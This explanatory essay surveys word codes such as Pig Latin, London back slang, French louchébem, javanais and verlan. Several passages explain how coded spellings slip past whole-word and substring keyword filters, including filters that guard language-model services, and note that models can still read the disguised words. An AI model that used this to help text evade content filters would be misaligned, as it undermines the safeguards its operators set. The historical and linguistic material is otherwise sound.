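# How Pig Latin, verlan and other word codes pass keyword filters and stay readable to language models

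## Word codes, keyword filters and language models

A word code is a rule that changes a word's form but not its meaning. Pig Latin, the best-known English example, moves any consonants before a word's first vowel to the end and adds "-ay", so "market" becomes "arketmay". If a word begins with a vowel, speakers only add a syllable, usually "-way" or "-yay", so "apple" becomes "appleway". French verlan reverses the order of syllables, and London street sellers used back slang, saying words roughly backwards.

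People use word codes such as Pig Latin and verlan to talk in front of others who don't know the rule, such as a parent at the dinner table or a customer at a butcher's counter, without being understood. More recently, people have also used them to get past keyword filters, which are programs that block or mask text containing a spelling on a stored list. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often read the disguised text even though nobody agreed on the rule with them beforehand. "Read" here means only that they can give the original word or respond as its meaning requires.

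### Argot and word codes

Word codes belong to the wider subject of argot, the vocabulary of a group. Scholars disagree about how much weight to give its role in keeping outsiders from understanding. OQLF's *argot*, a dictionary entry from Quebec's office for the French language, defines it as rather cryptic or playful language that members of a group use to set themselves apart from the uninitiated and to identify with their peers. That definition includes verlan. Roffé's *Dénominations des argot en France* reserves the term for languages that a social group habitually uses to conceal, which limits it to the speech of criminals and of the itinerant trades of former times. The broader definition is more useful for a comparison with filters, because a code that no longer hides anything from people may still get past a filter. It also fits the fieldwork in Saugera's *Open Louchébem*, which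 describes the rule-based argot of Paris butchers as a means of secrecy, a form of play and a way of building an identity around the craft.

Some argots have to be learned word by word. In Cockney rhyming slang, "apples", short for "apples and pears", means "stairs". Nothing in the sound of "apples" suggests "stairs", so a newcomer has to memorize each pair, whereas a newcomer to Pig Latin can disguise any word after learning one rule. A filter that blocked "apples" would also block ordinary uses of the word, but "arketmay", Pig Latin for "market", has no other use and is easy to block once somebody thinks of adding it to the list.

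A word code is reversible when a listener can recover the original word by running the rule backwards. To decode "arketmay", the listener takes off "-ay", which leaves "arketm", and moves the last consonant back to the front to get "market". Even this requires some knowledge of English, because the coded form does not show how many consonants moved. "Trash" becomes "ashtray" in Pig Latin, and a purely mechanical decoder might just as well turn "ashtray" into "rasht" or "htras". Among speakers who add "-way" to words that begin with a vowel, "ink" and "wink" both become "inkway", so the listener has to work out which is meant from the rest of the sentence, as in "a pen and a bottle of inkway".

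### How a keyword filter works

A simple keyword filter splits a text into words, compares each word with its list, and blocks the message or masks the word when it finds a match. The chat service Discord lets the people who run a community write up to three such lists, with up to 1,000 keywords in each, alongside lists that the company maintains. Matching ignores capitals but is otherwise exact, so the keyword "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter". *Auto Moderation*, Discord's documentation for programmers, calls this a whole-word match. The keyword has to stand between spaces, and if it does, the program can stop the message before anyone else receives it. Discourse, a program for running web forums, can either refuse the whole post with an error message or publish it with a row of black blocks in place of the word.

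Suppose that the stored list contains only "market" and "apple", and that a user types "See you at the arketmay". The program converts the message to lower case and splits it at the spaces into "see", "you", "at", "the" and "arketmay". It then checks whether any of these pieces is identical to an entry on the list. None is, so the message goes out unchanged, even though "arketmay" contains all six letters of "market", five of them in their original order.

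Some filters use substring matching, which looks for a listed spelling anywhere in the text, even inside longer words, without first splitting the text into words. The blogging software WordPress, whose source code is public, checks comments against a site owner's list this way, using a function called *wp_check_comment_disallowed_list*. The function searches the comment for each listed word in turn, ignoring capitalisation, and returns "true" at the first match. It also searches a copy of the comment with the formatting tags removed, so that a tag in the middle of a listed word cannot hide it. Removing the tags is a simple form of normalisation, which means turning disguised or irregular spellings back into standard ones before the check.

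A substring filter for "market" also misses "arketmay", because none of the word's six-letter sequences ("arketm", "rketma" and "ketmay") matches. A whole-word filter for "apple" misses "appleway", but a substring filter catches it, because Pig Latin only adds an ending to words that begin with a vowel and so leaves "apple" intact.

| Stored word | Word in the text | Whole-word match | Substring match |
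|---|---|---|---|
| market | market | yes | yes |
| market | arketmay | no | no |
| apple | appleway | no | yes |
| apple | pineapple | no | yes |

A substring filter catches some Pig Latin words because the rule happens to leave the original word in one piece. Verlan and back slang seldom leave the word intact because they rearrange it.

The last row of the table shows why administrators do not use substring matching for everything. According to Discord's guide, the keyword "cat" also flags "scathing" and "locate" if it is allowed to match anywhere. A developer on WordPress's bug tracker quoted a notice, shown to site owners beside one such list, that "press" will match "WordPress". Whole-word matching can also fail, because it relies on spaces, which not every language uses. One Discourse user complained that the watched word "test" was missed when it had Chinese characters directly on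 both sides. Another replied that this was intended, and that putting asterisks around the keyword would switch to looser matching.

Keyword filters are also used with language models. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, customers who build on Amazon's Bedrock service can list up to 10,000 words or short phrases for exact matching, both in what users send to a model and in what the model sends back. A filter that lists "market" may therefore miss "arketmay" and pass the message to a model that can read it.

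### What a language model does with the same text

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", and divides the remainder between "your" and "that". To produce text, the model chooses a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and predicts again. It is trained on an enormous body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model also learns a good deal about what words mean. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a reader who does not know "difficult" but keeps seeing it near "decision" and "steep hill", where "hard" also appears, could infer that the two words have similar meanings.

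Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of whole words would not be enough, because new words keep appearing and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, no list can hold them all. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin explain a widely used solution, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters as its units, merges the two units that most often appear side by side in a large collection of text, and repeats this step tens of thousands of times. Most common English words end up as single tokens. A word that did not appear in that text is split into known pieces, such as "low" and "er" for "lower", and a very unusual string may, in the worst case, be split into separate letters.

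A language model also has a list, which may run to 200,000 tokens. A filter ignores any word that isn't on its list, whereas a word missing from the token list reaches the model in smaller pieces. "Arketmay", for example, would perhaps arrive as "ark", "et" and "may", depending on how the developers built the list. The entries don't define words or mark them as banned. How the model uses the pieces depends on its training and the surrounding text. In "she bought fish at the arketmay", the earlier words already make a place that sells fish a likely continuation.

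Language models may still have trouble with Pig Latin, because it moves letters around and tokens hide individual letters. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that, until recently, large models could not count the r's in "strawberry". A model with that weakness might well fail to move the "m" in "arketm" back to the front. Tests with Pig Latin itself are needed to find out how well models read it.

A related dispute is whether a system that learns by prediction can follow a rule or only repeats patterns from its training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples of the desired output. They designed the rules to run against the usual patterns of written language, so that a model that fell back on familiar phrasing would get them wrong. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and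 two settings of Qwen, collecting fifty answers from each for every rule. Some models did much better than others, but some translations matched the answer key exactly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues chose their models partly for openness and simplicity, so the failures provide little evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Applying a stated rule is also a different task from recognising a disguised word when nobody has mentioned a rule.

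### The filter as a first-time listener

People who don't know a word code can learn it by hearing it often. A child who hears "arketmay" every Saturday, shortly before the family goes shopping, will eventually work it out. Some coded words become so familiar that they turn into ordinary slang, as "ixnay" (from "nix") and "amscray" (from "scram") did in American English. A keyword filter, by contrast, treats the thousandth "arketmay" exactly as it treated the first. This suggests why old spoken codes, which were made to confuse people who hadn't yet learned them, also work on modern filters.

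There are reasons to doubt that a keyword filter resembles a person hearing a word code for the first time, though the answer depends on whom each code kept out and for how long. Even a listener who has never met Pig Latin notices that somebody is speaking oddly, and can ask about it or become suspicious, whereas a filter that finds no match gives no sign that there was anything to find. A filter's owner can also learn the code and add "arketmay" to the list in under a minute, and the program will then catch that spelling every time, without the lapses of a tired parent. It is also far from clear that the historical codes depended on listeners being new to them. If a London street seller's customers heard back slang every week for years and still could not follow it, something other than novelty kept them out, perhaps the speed of the speech or their own lack of interest, neither of which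 would hinder a filter.

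## Back slang among London street sellers

By the mid-nineteenth century, London's costermongers, who bought fish, fruit and vegetables at the markets and sold them in the streets, had their own word code, back slang. The journalist Henry Mayhew described it from conversations with them in *London Labour and the London Poor, Volume 1*, first published in 1851. The other main account is in *The Slang Dictionary*, which the publisher John Camden Hotten first issued under a longer title in 1859. The 1874 edition has a long chapter on back slang, but by then Hotten had died and an unnamed editor had revised the text, which matters where the two books disagree.

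### Saying words backwards

The basic rule was to pronounce a word roughly backwards. Some words were simply reversed, so "beer" became "reeb", "boy" became "yob", and "market" became "tekram". Many others needed adjusting because they were unpronounceable in reverse. "Pound" gives "dnuop", so the sellers rearranged the letters and said "dunop". "Cold" gives "dloc", so they added a vowel to make "deloc", and "drunk" became "kennurd" in the same way. An "h" at the end of a reversed word became "tch", so "half" became "flatch", the usual word for a halfpenny. The pairs "th" and "sh" stayed in order, as in "erth" for "three" and "shif" for "fish".

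| Word | Exact reversal | Sellers' form | Sellers' form reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| market | tekram | tekram | market |
| penny | ynnep | yenep | peney |
| police | ecilop | esclop | polcse |
| cold | dloc | deloc | coled |
| pound | dnuop | dunop | ponud |

Decoding back slang therefore takes a little guessing. An English speaker who reverses a word and gets "peney" will recognize "penny", but a program that reversed every word and looked for an exact match on its list would recover "market" and miss the other four. Plurals were harder to decode because the sellers added the "s" after reversing the word. "Woman" was "nammow" and "women" was "nammows", which reads backwards as "swomman".

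Some of the vocabulary followed no rule. A sovereign, the gold coin worth twenty shillings, was a "couter". A shilling was a "gen", short for "generalize", which the sellers believed to be "shilling" backwards. Elevenpence was "leven", which barely disguised the word, but one seller told Mayhew that nobody had improved it because the sum almost never came up. Another seller, who invented words for the others, said he had no system and just gave a known word a new ending. A newcomer had to learn such words one at a time, as with rhyming slang.

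The sellers' most elaborate back slang was for money. They put a reversed number in front of the coin's name, so "owt-yenep" was twopence and "erth-yenep" threepence. For larger sums they multiplied, so fifteen shillings was "erth-evif-gen", three times five shillings. According to *The Slang Dictionary*, speakers who wanted to confuse even their friends could agree to add instead. "Exis-evif", six and five, then meant eleven for pence but thirty for shillings.

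### What the sellers hid, and from whom

According to Mayhew, the sellers used back slang mainly to keep other traders from following their bargaining at market and their talk about the day's work and profits. He names Irish sellers in particular, along with any fellow trader who had not learned the code. A rival who overheard what a man had paid for his apples would know how far the man could afford to drop his price.

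Sellers also used back slang to talk about their goods and customers. "Kennetseeno" meant "stinking" and was used mostly for fish. If an old woman haggled at a barrow and left without buying, the owner might call out "Cool the delo nammow" ("Look at the old woman") to warn his neighbours to expect trouble from her.

The police were the third audience, since a constable could order a seller to move his barrow on. When one came near, the sellers warned each other with "Cool the esclop" ("Look at the police") or simply "Cool him". "Cool" is "look" reversed by ear, and is also an ordinary English word. Mayhew heard a story, told as a great joke, about a very stout new policeman who was sweating heavily and took offence when a seller said "Cool him". He seems to have taken "cool" in its ordinary English sense. The word would pose the same problem for a keyword filter as "apples" does in rhyming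 slang.

According to an essay on The Victorian Web (2006), a site about nineteenth-century Britain, secrecy in front of customers probably mattered little, because costermongers worked alone and had no assistant with whom to agree on an overcharge. This is a fair objection to that supposed use of back slang, but it doesn't apply to bargaining at market or warning about policemen, which both involved other sellers.

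But much back slang had little to do with business. In the beer-shops Mayhew describes, a man would remark that "Bill made a doogheno hit this morning", meaning that Bill had done well. Another would ask a man coming in to pay for a "top o' reeb", a pot of beer. If strangers were present, the sellers used more slang, until even people who knew some of it were lost, and enjoyed watching them struggle. The 1874 dictionary likewise says that costermongers used slang "in public much more than in private". Speaking it in front of others marked a seller as a member of the group, though it may not have been the best way to keep a secret. Many who had turned to street selling after failing in another trade did business without ever learning it. Boys used it most, followed by men, girls and women.

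### A boy new to the trade

Mayhew reported that most costermongers could not read or write when he explained why so few of them appeared in the census. Reversing a word is much harder without knowing how to spell it, yet boys with no family in the trade picked up the code quickly.

Mayhew tested one of the boys, who was proud of his slang. The boy had not been selling for long, and his parents had lived in the country until shortly before. Mayhew asked for the costermongers' word for "hippopotamus", and the boy answered "musatoppop" without much trouble. For "equestrian", which Mayhew had thought of on seeing a playbill, he answered "nirtseque" a little more slowly. He could not manage "good-naturedly". Mayhew made him say it twice more but could make out only a gabble ending in an emphatic "doog".

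The boy had probably never needed a word for a hippopotamus at his barrow, so he must have worked out the first two answers as he spoke. "Nirtseque" is almost exact: it lacks the "a" of "equestrian" and keeps "qu" in its usual order. "Musatoppop" is rougher. The last syllable, "mus", moves to the front without being reversed, "pot" turns into "top", and the "hi" disappears. This is roughly what one would expect from someone reversing words by ear, though the spellings are Mayhew's and three words from one boy are limited evidence.

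The boy failed to reverse "good-naturedly" properly. The only piece that came out clearly was the ending, "doog", which he already knew because all the sellers used it for "good". Hotten thought that speakers normally relied on memory like this, soon learning a large stock of coded words by heart and conversing "rather from the memory than the understanding".

The words themselves are further evidence for this. The Victorian Web essay points out that back slang follows spelling more closely than sound. "Talk" became "klat", keeping the silent "l", although reversing the sounds would give something like "caught". "Knife" became "efink", although reversing the sounds would give "fine". A man who could not spell "knife" could not have worked out "efink" himself, so he must have learned it from others, and somebody who could spell must have invented it. The essay suggests a single, better-educated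 inventor, but several sellers with a little schooling could equally have invented the slang, and that would better explain oddities such as "zeb" for "best".

Back slang's everyday vocabulary was small. The glossary in the 1874 dictionary has roughly 150 entries, chiefly coins, sums of money, vegetables, fruit, fish and prison sentences. Mayhew agreed that most speakers kept to words that concerned their trade, but added that the sharper ones took the code much further and that it could grow without limit. Speakers therefore relied on memory for everyday words and on the reversal rule for unusual ones. Researchers have also tried to test whether a language model relies on memory or a rule when it decodes Pig Latin.

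### What a listener could follow

According to the 1874 *Slang Dictionary*, people who heard back slang for the first time never traced the words to their originals by reversing them. A reader can read "reeb" from right to left, but a listener has to remember the sound, suspect that it is backwards, reverse it and correct the result while the speaker keeps talking. Nothing in "yannep", the dictionary's spelling of "yenep", suggests reversing it.

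In an earlier text of Hotten's, almost the same sentence describes the young street sellers themselves, who had grown up with "yenep" and "esclop", regarded them as proper words, and never thought of turning them round. That description fits well with what Hotten says about memory. The later editor applied the remark to strangers instead, without saying what experience he was relying on, so the claim is plausible but we have only his word for it.

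Mayhew knew how back slang worked and had collected its price words, but when the boy he had tested talked at him in it for a minute or more, he understood nothing because the boy spoke so fast. The boy was making a request to buy more walnuts. Mayhew also thought that tone, looks, shrugs and winks carried much of the meaning. The sellers' secrecy therefore depended partly on the speed of live talk. Back slang typed into a chat window would lose that protection, because a reader can take as long as necessary to work out a word like "tunlaw" (walnut).

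The rest of the sentence gave the listener some help. In "Bill made a doogheno hit this morning", five of the seven words are plain English or a name, "hit" is ordinary slang for a success, and only "doogheno" is in code. The 1874 dictionary puts the slang words at less than forty per cent "to the rest" of a costermonger's talk, even when he was trying his hardest. Taken literally, this means fewer than 40 slang words for every 100 others, or less than about 29 per cent of everything he said. The editor does not mention counting anything, so the figure is best read as an impression that most of the talk was ordinary English.

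Sellers could hide a lot by coding only a few words. According to the same chapter, when they kept up back slang for a whole evening, they coded "the chief words". A listener who missed only the price and the name of the goods would miss the point of the conversation. The uncoded words narrow down what the coded ones could mean, which helps a listener who knows the trade or a language model that reads the whole sentence, but a keyword filter can't use that context.

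### Did the police understand?

One costermonger told Mayhew that Irish sellers could not follow the code at all, Jewish sellers managed better, and some young market salesmen understood a little. "The police don't understand us at all," he said, and added that it would be a pity if they did. The 1874 dictionary's editor disagreed, writing that it was "only fair to assume" that the police knew as much back slang as the sellers, or more. The editor added that every child in a rough neighbourhood knew what "Cool the esclop" meant, and that anybody of modest ability could learn the sellers' whole vocabulary in a couple of hours.

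Neither is a very good witness. The costermonger was boasting to a visitor about how clever his people were. He could judge only by how policemen behaved, and a policeman who understood had good reason to hide it. The editor says he was only assuming. Neither he nor Mayhew quotes a policeman on the subject in their chapters on the language.

The two accounts are also not independent. The dictionary repeats the sellers' boast about the Irish and the Jews in nearly Mayhew's words before dismissing it as "a poor fiction". It also borrows his judgement that the code offered nothing new to students of language, then warns that costermongers are unreliable, especially those who had confided in Mayhew. Hotten did collect some words himself. In the preface to his first edition, reprinted in an 1869 copy of *The Slang Dictionary*, he says that street singers gathered words for him, that others checked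 them, and that a printer got him help from costermongers, but he also acknowledges a continual debt to Mayhew. Hotten's collecting gives some independent support to the word lists but none to the claim about the police.

Besides, the couple of hours and the knowing policemen probably came from the editor who succeeded Hotten, not from Hotten himself. *A Critical Study of John Camden Hotten and The Slang Dictionary* (Djordjevic, 2010) lists four editions in his lifetime, in 1859, 1860, 1864 and 1872. The 1869 copy, a printing of the third, still summarises the chapter in its table of contents as "The Back Slang unknown to the Police", so Hotten's own book had agreed with Mayhew's costermonger for years. Hotten died on 14 June 1873, according to Art and Popular Culture's *John Camden Hotten*. The preface to the revised *Slang Dictionary* is dated 20 December 1873 and signed "The Editor", and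 its writer explains that his predecessor "did not live" to see the new edition.

Both accounts could be right about their own time. They are more than twenty years apart, and the editor remarks that back slang had become very common since the early editions and was now spoken in the public markets. A companion essay on The Victorian Web, about rhyming slang, gives another reason to think that the police learned to understand back slang. Policemen were recruited from the same streets, so they would have grown up with the local slang. This argument also rests on likelihood, but it is strong and would apply to 1850 as well as to 1873.

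Whether a policeman understood back slang probably depended on his experience and on what the sellers were saying. The stout newcomer was baffled, but a constable with a year or two on the same beat had almost certainly learned the word for a policeman, which he must have heard whenever he turned a corner. Following two men who were settling a price at full speed was much harder, as Mayhew found with the walnuts. The warning worked even if the policeman understood it, because the other sellers had still heard it, but a price was no longer secret once a rival understood it.

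Learning 150 glossary entries in a couple of hours would leave 48 seconds for each, which might be enough to recognise them in print. The learner would also need a list or a friend in the trade, and after 1859 anybody could buy the list from Hotten. An outsider could therefore learn back slang without much effort, but was unlikely to work it out just by overhearing street sellers, and most people had no reason to try.

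This may be why back slang survived being published. The 1874 dictionary already reported that the purest back slang was spoken at London's new meat market, and by the end of the century butchers had taken it over while the costermongers were forgetting it. Unlike a costermonger, a butcher had an assistant, and the two could use back slang to agree in front of a customer how much to charge her. "Yob" entered ordinary English, as many verlan words later entered ordinary French, but most of the vocabulary stayed in the shops. A correspondent told the Victorian Web essayist about a butcher in Penge, in south London, just before the First World War. When a customer he disliked came in, he would tell his assistant to "tuck the dillo woc a tib of dillo woc", meaning to cut the old cow a bit of old cow. Hotten's glossary had been on sale for more than fifty years, but the butcher evidently still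 expected her not to understand.

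## A schoolboy's coded letter of 1823 and the French butchers' louchébem

French butchers also have a word code for talking in front of customers, louchébem, and some still use it. Most early records of such French codes are single words in slang dictionaries or convicts' letters. A longer example is a letter that Benjamin Boubée, a 13-year-old pupil at a Catholic school in Toulouse, wrote in October 1823 to his school friend Maurice de Guérin, who later became a writer. Bach (2017) published the letter in *Tracing the origins of verlan in an early nineteenth century text?* and calls it the only known text from before the twentieth century with features of verlan.

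The letter opens in Occitan, the regional language of southern France. Boubée calls his friend "catêto" ("kitty") and remembers promising to write in Latin, which he calls "Latin vermin". But few people want to do that in the holidays, so he drops the idea, switches to French and scrambles many of the longer words.

### Swapping the first two onsets

Boubée's basic rule was to swap the first two onsets of a word. An onset is the consonant or consonants before a syllable's vowel. "Toujours" ("always") has the onsets "t" and "j", so it became "joutours". "Toulouse" became "Loutouse". The vowels and any consonants that closed a syllable stayed in place.

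He would have got the same result for "Toulouse" by swapping the first two syllables whole instead of just their onsets, because both have the vowel "ou". For the port of Toulon, swapping the onsets gives "Louton", while swapping the syllables, as in modern verlan, gives "Lontou". Bach cites records of both as slang names for the place.

Many words needed some adjustment, and a few broke the rule.

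| Ordinary word | Boubée's form | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| encore (again) | enroce | swapped the next two onsets, because the word starts with a vowel |
| presque (nearly) | quespre | moved "pr" as a unit |
| lettre (letter) | telre | moved the "t" and left the "r" |
| repartir (set off again) | retarpir | ignored the prefix "re-" |
| désirais (wanted) | séridais | moved all three onsets |
| amitié (friendship) | tamiié | moved the "t" to the front |

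He was not consistent either. "Campagne" ("countryside") appears once as "pancagne", which follows the rule, and once as "Gnanpacue", which does not. "Longtemps" ("a long time") appears both unchanged and as "tonglemp". He also left a stray "d" before "jéda" (from "déjà", "already") and a stray "p" before "voupoir" (from "pouvoir", "be able to"), as if he had started to write the ordinary word and caught himself. These slips suggest that he worked the words out as he wrote, like the boy who turned "hippopotamus" round for Mayhew, rather than recalling a vocabulary he knew by heart.

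He seems to have worked by sound as well as spelling. The double "t" of "lettre" is a single sound, and he moved it as one, writing "telre" rather than "teltre". He apparently added a "u" in "Gnanpacue" to keep the "c" hard, but he didn't in "enroce", so a French reader would pronounce that "c" as "s" unless they had already recognised "encore". One of the paper's reviewers took this dependence on ordinary spelling as a sign that the boys used the code mainly in writing. Bach answers that they could have spoken it too.

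### What a filter would miss in the letter

Boubée changed 53 of the 288 words in the French part of the letter, or about 18 per cent, well below the 1874 *Slang Dictionary*'s figure for back slang. He left every one-syllable word alone, though speakers of modern verlan often change them. He changed nearly 60 per cent of the 89 longer words. Bach describes all the changed words as content words (nouns, verbs and adverbs, rather than words like "for" and "my"), but Bach's own count includes one conjunction, "comme" ("because"), which became "moce". More than half of the changed words are verbs.

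In one sentence Boubée writes "je suis nevu a Loutouse pour te métoigner mon tamiié pour toi". In ordinary French this would be "je suis venu à Toulouse pour te témoigner mon amitié pour toi", or "I have come to Toulouse to show you my friendship". A keyword filter that listed "venu", "Toulouse", "témoigner" and "amitié" would miss all four, even with substring matching, because none of those spellings appears in the coded sentence.

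A reader who knows French has many more clues. The eight unchanged words mean "I have … to … to … you my … for you". "Nevu" stands where a verb of movement would fit, "Loutouse" has the capital letter of a name, and only a few things are likely to come between "my" and "for you" in a letter to a friend. Boubée also headed the letter "Toulouse ce 11 octobre 1823" and gave his Toulouse address at the end, both in plain French. A filter that checked the whole letter would stop it at the first word, "Toulouse", but only because he left that word uncoded.

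Adding the schoolboy's coded forms to a filter's blocklist would be awkward. "Campagne" would need two entries. "Causer" ("chat") became "saucer", which is also a French verb for mopping up sauce, so blocking it would produce false positives in text about food.

Nothing in the letter seems to need hiding. Boubée is bored in the country, looks forward to gossiping with his friend again and wants somebody's address. But the boys may have used the code more secretively at school. In January 1822, soon after arriving there, Guérin told his sister Eugénie that a classmate was starting to speak "my language" and that the two of them could communicate without anyone suspecting. Bach thinks Guérin probably meant this code. He is unlikely to have meant French, Occitan or Latin, because pupils and teachers all knew them, and the classmate had begun to speak the language within a few weeks at most.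 Bach's guess is reasonable, although Guérin neither described the language nor named the classmate. If Bach is right, teachers and other pupils did not understand the code, at least as far as Guérin could tell.

### From "boucher" to "loucherbem"

"Louchébem" is "boucher", the French word for "butcher", in the butchers' own code. The speaker replaces the initial "b" with "l" to get "loucher", then adds the "b" and the ending "-em" to get "loucherbem". The modern spelling omits the "r", which is silent, as it is in "boucher". Louchébem is the butchers' form of an older code, largonji, whose name is formed from "jargon" in the same way, but with the ending "-i".

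Pig Latin would turn "boucher" into "oucherbay", without putting an "l" at the front. The codes differ more when a word begins with a vowel or already begins with "l". Ozburn and Schellenberg (2018), in *Largonji des Loucherbems*, found that largonji moves the first onset that is not an "l", even from the middle of a word. "Laver" ("wash") therefore becomes "lalervem", with the new "l" in place of the "v". "Artichaut" ("artichoke") becomes something like "arlichoté", while Pig Latin gives "artichautway".

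To decode "lalervem", a listener removes "-em" and moves the "v" back to replace one of the two "l"s. Replacing the first gives "valer", which is not a French word, and replacing the second gives "laver". So the listener needs to know some French as well as the rule, just as a Pig Latin listener needs English to get from "ashtray" to "trash". The listener also has to recognise the ending, which varies.

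People around Pertuis, a town in Provence, speak a variety they call louchébeum. Hardy (2023), in *Analyse sociolinguistique du louchébeum*, reports that the ending there depends on the word's first letter, so "bière" ("beer") becomes "lièrebeum" and "merci" ("thanks") becomes "lercimiq". A guide by local enthusiasts turns "lapin" ("rabbit") into "lapinlèss" and "avion" ("aeroplane") into "lavionlèss". This leaves both original words intact, unlike the Paris rule, so a substring filter would catch them.

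### Customers, teachers and football opponents

According to Saugera, the butchers borrowed louchébem from largonji, which appears in the argot of the so-called "dangerous classes", who used it to keep the authorities from understanding them. Hardy, in *Secret argots and exclusion*, describes how Paris butchers use louchébem to discuss the quality of the meat or how to sell it without the customer at the counter understanding.

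Saugera did fieldwork with 233 butchers between 2016 and 2022 and found louchébem still in use in some traditional shops, where butchers use it to discuss meat quality, prices and what customers like. The words seem to have changed little. In 1985, Marc Plénat published an analysis of a largonji word list from 1889, and in 1991 Françoise Mandelbaum-Reiner reported largonji words as people then spoke them. Bach compared the two sets and found them very similar, once the old spellings are read with the sounds of the original French words.

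Customers have long been able to learn the butchers' code. The lexicographer Lorédan Larchey published a list of largonji words in 1883, and the rule is now on the internet. Saugera calls the code an "open secret" and finds that publicity has made it less secret and fossilised part of its vocabulary. The decline of the traditional butcher's shop also threatens it. But a customer who could look up the rule at home may still miss a remark made over the counter, for the same reason that Hotten's glossary did little harm to back slang.

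The Pertuis speakers used louchébeum to keep teachers and football opponents from understanding them. Hardy questioned fourteen speakers, none of whom worked as a butcher, and many had never heard of the Paris butchers' argot or had discovered it only recently. Most had picked up louchébeum at school or at a football club between the 1950s and about 2000. They used it cautiously in class, since a teacher from the area might know it. On the pitch they used it for tactics, and one player gave the example "lartpeum à laucheguess", from "part à gauche" ("go left"). The code only had to delay opponents briefly, because one who worked out the call ten seconds later would be too late to react.

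Louchébem did not always stay secret from children at home. A man born in 1973 told Hardy that his parents had taught him nothing, but that he came to understand it by listening to his father talk with friends. Another speaker said that his sons, aged three and five, were beginning to follow it. A third still uses it with his wife to discuss sensitive subjects in front of their children, who may understand some of it. These are only a few people's recollections, but they are direct evidence that listeners can learn such a code by overhearing it. Children can do this more easily than a butcher's customers because they hear their parents for years and can see what they are talking about, while a customer hears only a few words.

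Some people in Pertuis say that Resistance fighters hiding in the nearby Luberon hills used louchébeum during the Second World War so that the Germans would not understand them. Others say that petty criminals who had known the Paris slaughterhouses brought it when they came to work in Pertuis after the war. Hardy considers both stories plausible but has no decisive proof of either. Some family memories date the code to the 1920s, but she found no speaker born before 1946 who could confirm its use before 1950. Similar stories about the Resistance in Paris also call for caution.

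### Javanais and a newspaper with its own key

Another French code, javanais, became fashionable in Paris in the 1850s. Its speakers put "av" before each vowel sound, so "le public" becomes "lave pavublavic". The name is French for "Javanese", but the code has no known connection with Java beyond the pun. A journalist who overheard it at a ball in 1855 thought it childish and completely transparent, but admitted that people spoke it fluently enough to baffle the cleverest listeners. *Le javanais de Victor Noir* (Galli, 2023) quotes him in its study of the code's most ambitious use, a satirical newspaper written almost entirely in javanais.

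In 1868 Victor Noir, a young journalist opposed to Napoleon III, published the only issue of *La Gazette de Java*, an eight-page, 50-centime paper. In one item, a prize ox is nearly arrested because it is so big that the prefect of police mistakes it for an unlawful crowd. The jokes often mocked the powerful, but the code can't have been meant to hide them from the police, because the editors printed the key in plain French on page 2. For readers, solving the code was part of the fun. The editors also claimed that nearly all Parisians spoke javanais, which probably helped sales.

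A keyword filter would still miss "pavublavic", even though the key came with the newspaper. Deleting every "av" would not always recover the original word, because the newspaper spells "avoir" ("have") as "avavavoir", which would be reduced to "oir". The table applies the four rules to the same two words.

| Code | boucher (butcher) | artichaut (artichoke) |
|---|---|---|
| Boubée's rule | chouber | architaut |
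| Pig Latin | oucherbay | artichautway |
| Largonji | loucherbem | arlichoté (spelled by sound) |
| Javanais | bavouchaver | avartavichavaut |

Only "artichautway" contains the original word unbroken. A French reader would probably guess "avartavichavaut" sooner than "loucherbem", because javanais keeps all the letters in their original order.

### Why early slang looks criminal

Scholars have generally believed that verlan began as slang among prisoners and convicts, perhaps largely because of which documents survive. Bach points out that the sources for French slang before the nineteenth century are mostly court files. Valdman (2000), in *La Langue des faubourgs et des banlieues*, cites the 1455 trial of the Coquillards, a band of thieves, forgers and cheats. According to a document from the time of the trial, they had a language that other people could not understand unless they were taught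 it. The court had good reason to take an interest in what the accused said to each other, and courts keep their records. Schoolchildren could have had similar languages that nobody wrote down.

The direct evidence for a prison origin is also thin. Bach shows that "linspré", for "prince", one of the usual examples of early verlan, is really largonji, because "l" replaces "pr", which moves to the end and takes the suffix "-é". Eugène-François Vidocq, a former convict who became a detective, published the word in 1837. "Lontou", in a convict's letter of 1842, fits verlan, but it is a single word and nearly twenty years later than Boubée's letter. The eighteenth-century nicknames "Bonbour", for the royal house of Bourbon, and "Sispi", for Pope Pius VI ("Pie Six" in French), also fit, but neither is obviously thieves' talk.

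Javanais had a similar reputation. The brothers Edmond and Jules de Goncourt, who kept a journal of Parisian life, associated it with prostitutes. But in 1858 they recorded with some surprise that boarders at a girls' school in Saint-Denis had invented it, in a more complicated form, to keep the assistant teachers from understanding them. The entry, which Galli quotes, is hearsay, but the people who made a code notorious need not have invented it.

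Boubée's school was strict, conservative and far removed from the underworld. It had about 500 pupils in 1817, educated the sons of the royalist gentry and dressed them as clergymen. One letter does not prove that schoolboys invented verlan, and Bach does not claim that they did. Bach regards the boys' code as a precursor of verlan and not its ancestor, because their rule differed from the modern one and probably only a handful of them knew it. But the letter shows that such a code could circulate among respectable children long before anyone recorded one among them. The letter probably survived by accident, since it is the only remaining letter from Guérin's childhood that his family did not write.

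## Verlan in modern France

Modern verlan swaps whole syllables, whereas Boubée in 1823 mostly swapped only their onsets. It took hold in the late 1970s and early 1980s among young people in the banlieues, the suburbs where the French government had built high-rise estates for immigrant workers. Songs and films spread it much more widely, and most French speakers now know "meuf", from "femme" ("woman").

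### From "l'envers" to "verlan"

The name "verlan" follows the code's own rule. "L'envers" ("the reverse") has two syllables, "l'en" and "vers". Swapping them gives "vers-l'en", which people spell by ear as "verlan". The same swap turns "français" ("French") into "céfran", "métro" into "tromé" and "bonjour" into "jourbon". According to Valdman, this simple swap produces most verlan words.

Speakers can cut a three-syllable word in two places. Cutting "cigarette" after the first syllable gives "garetsi", and cutting it after the second gives "retsiga". Three-syllable words are rare in verlan. Valdman notes that only 69 of the 1,010 coded words that the linguist Fabrice Antoine collected had three syllables.

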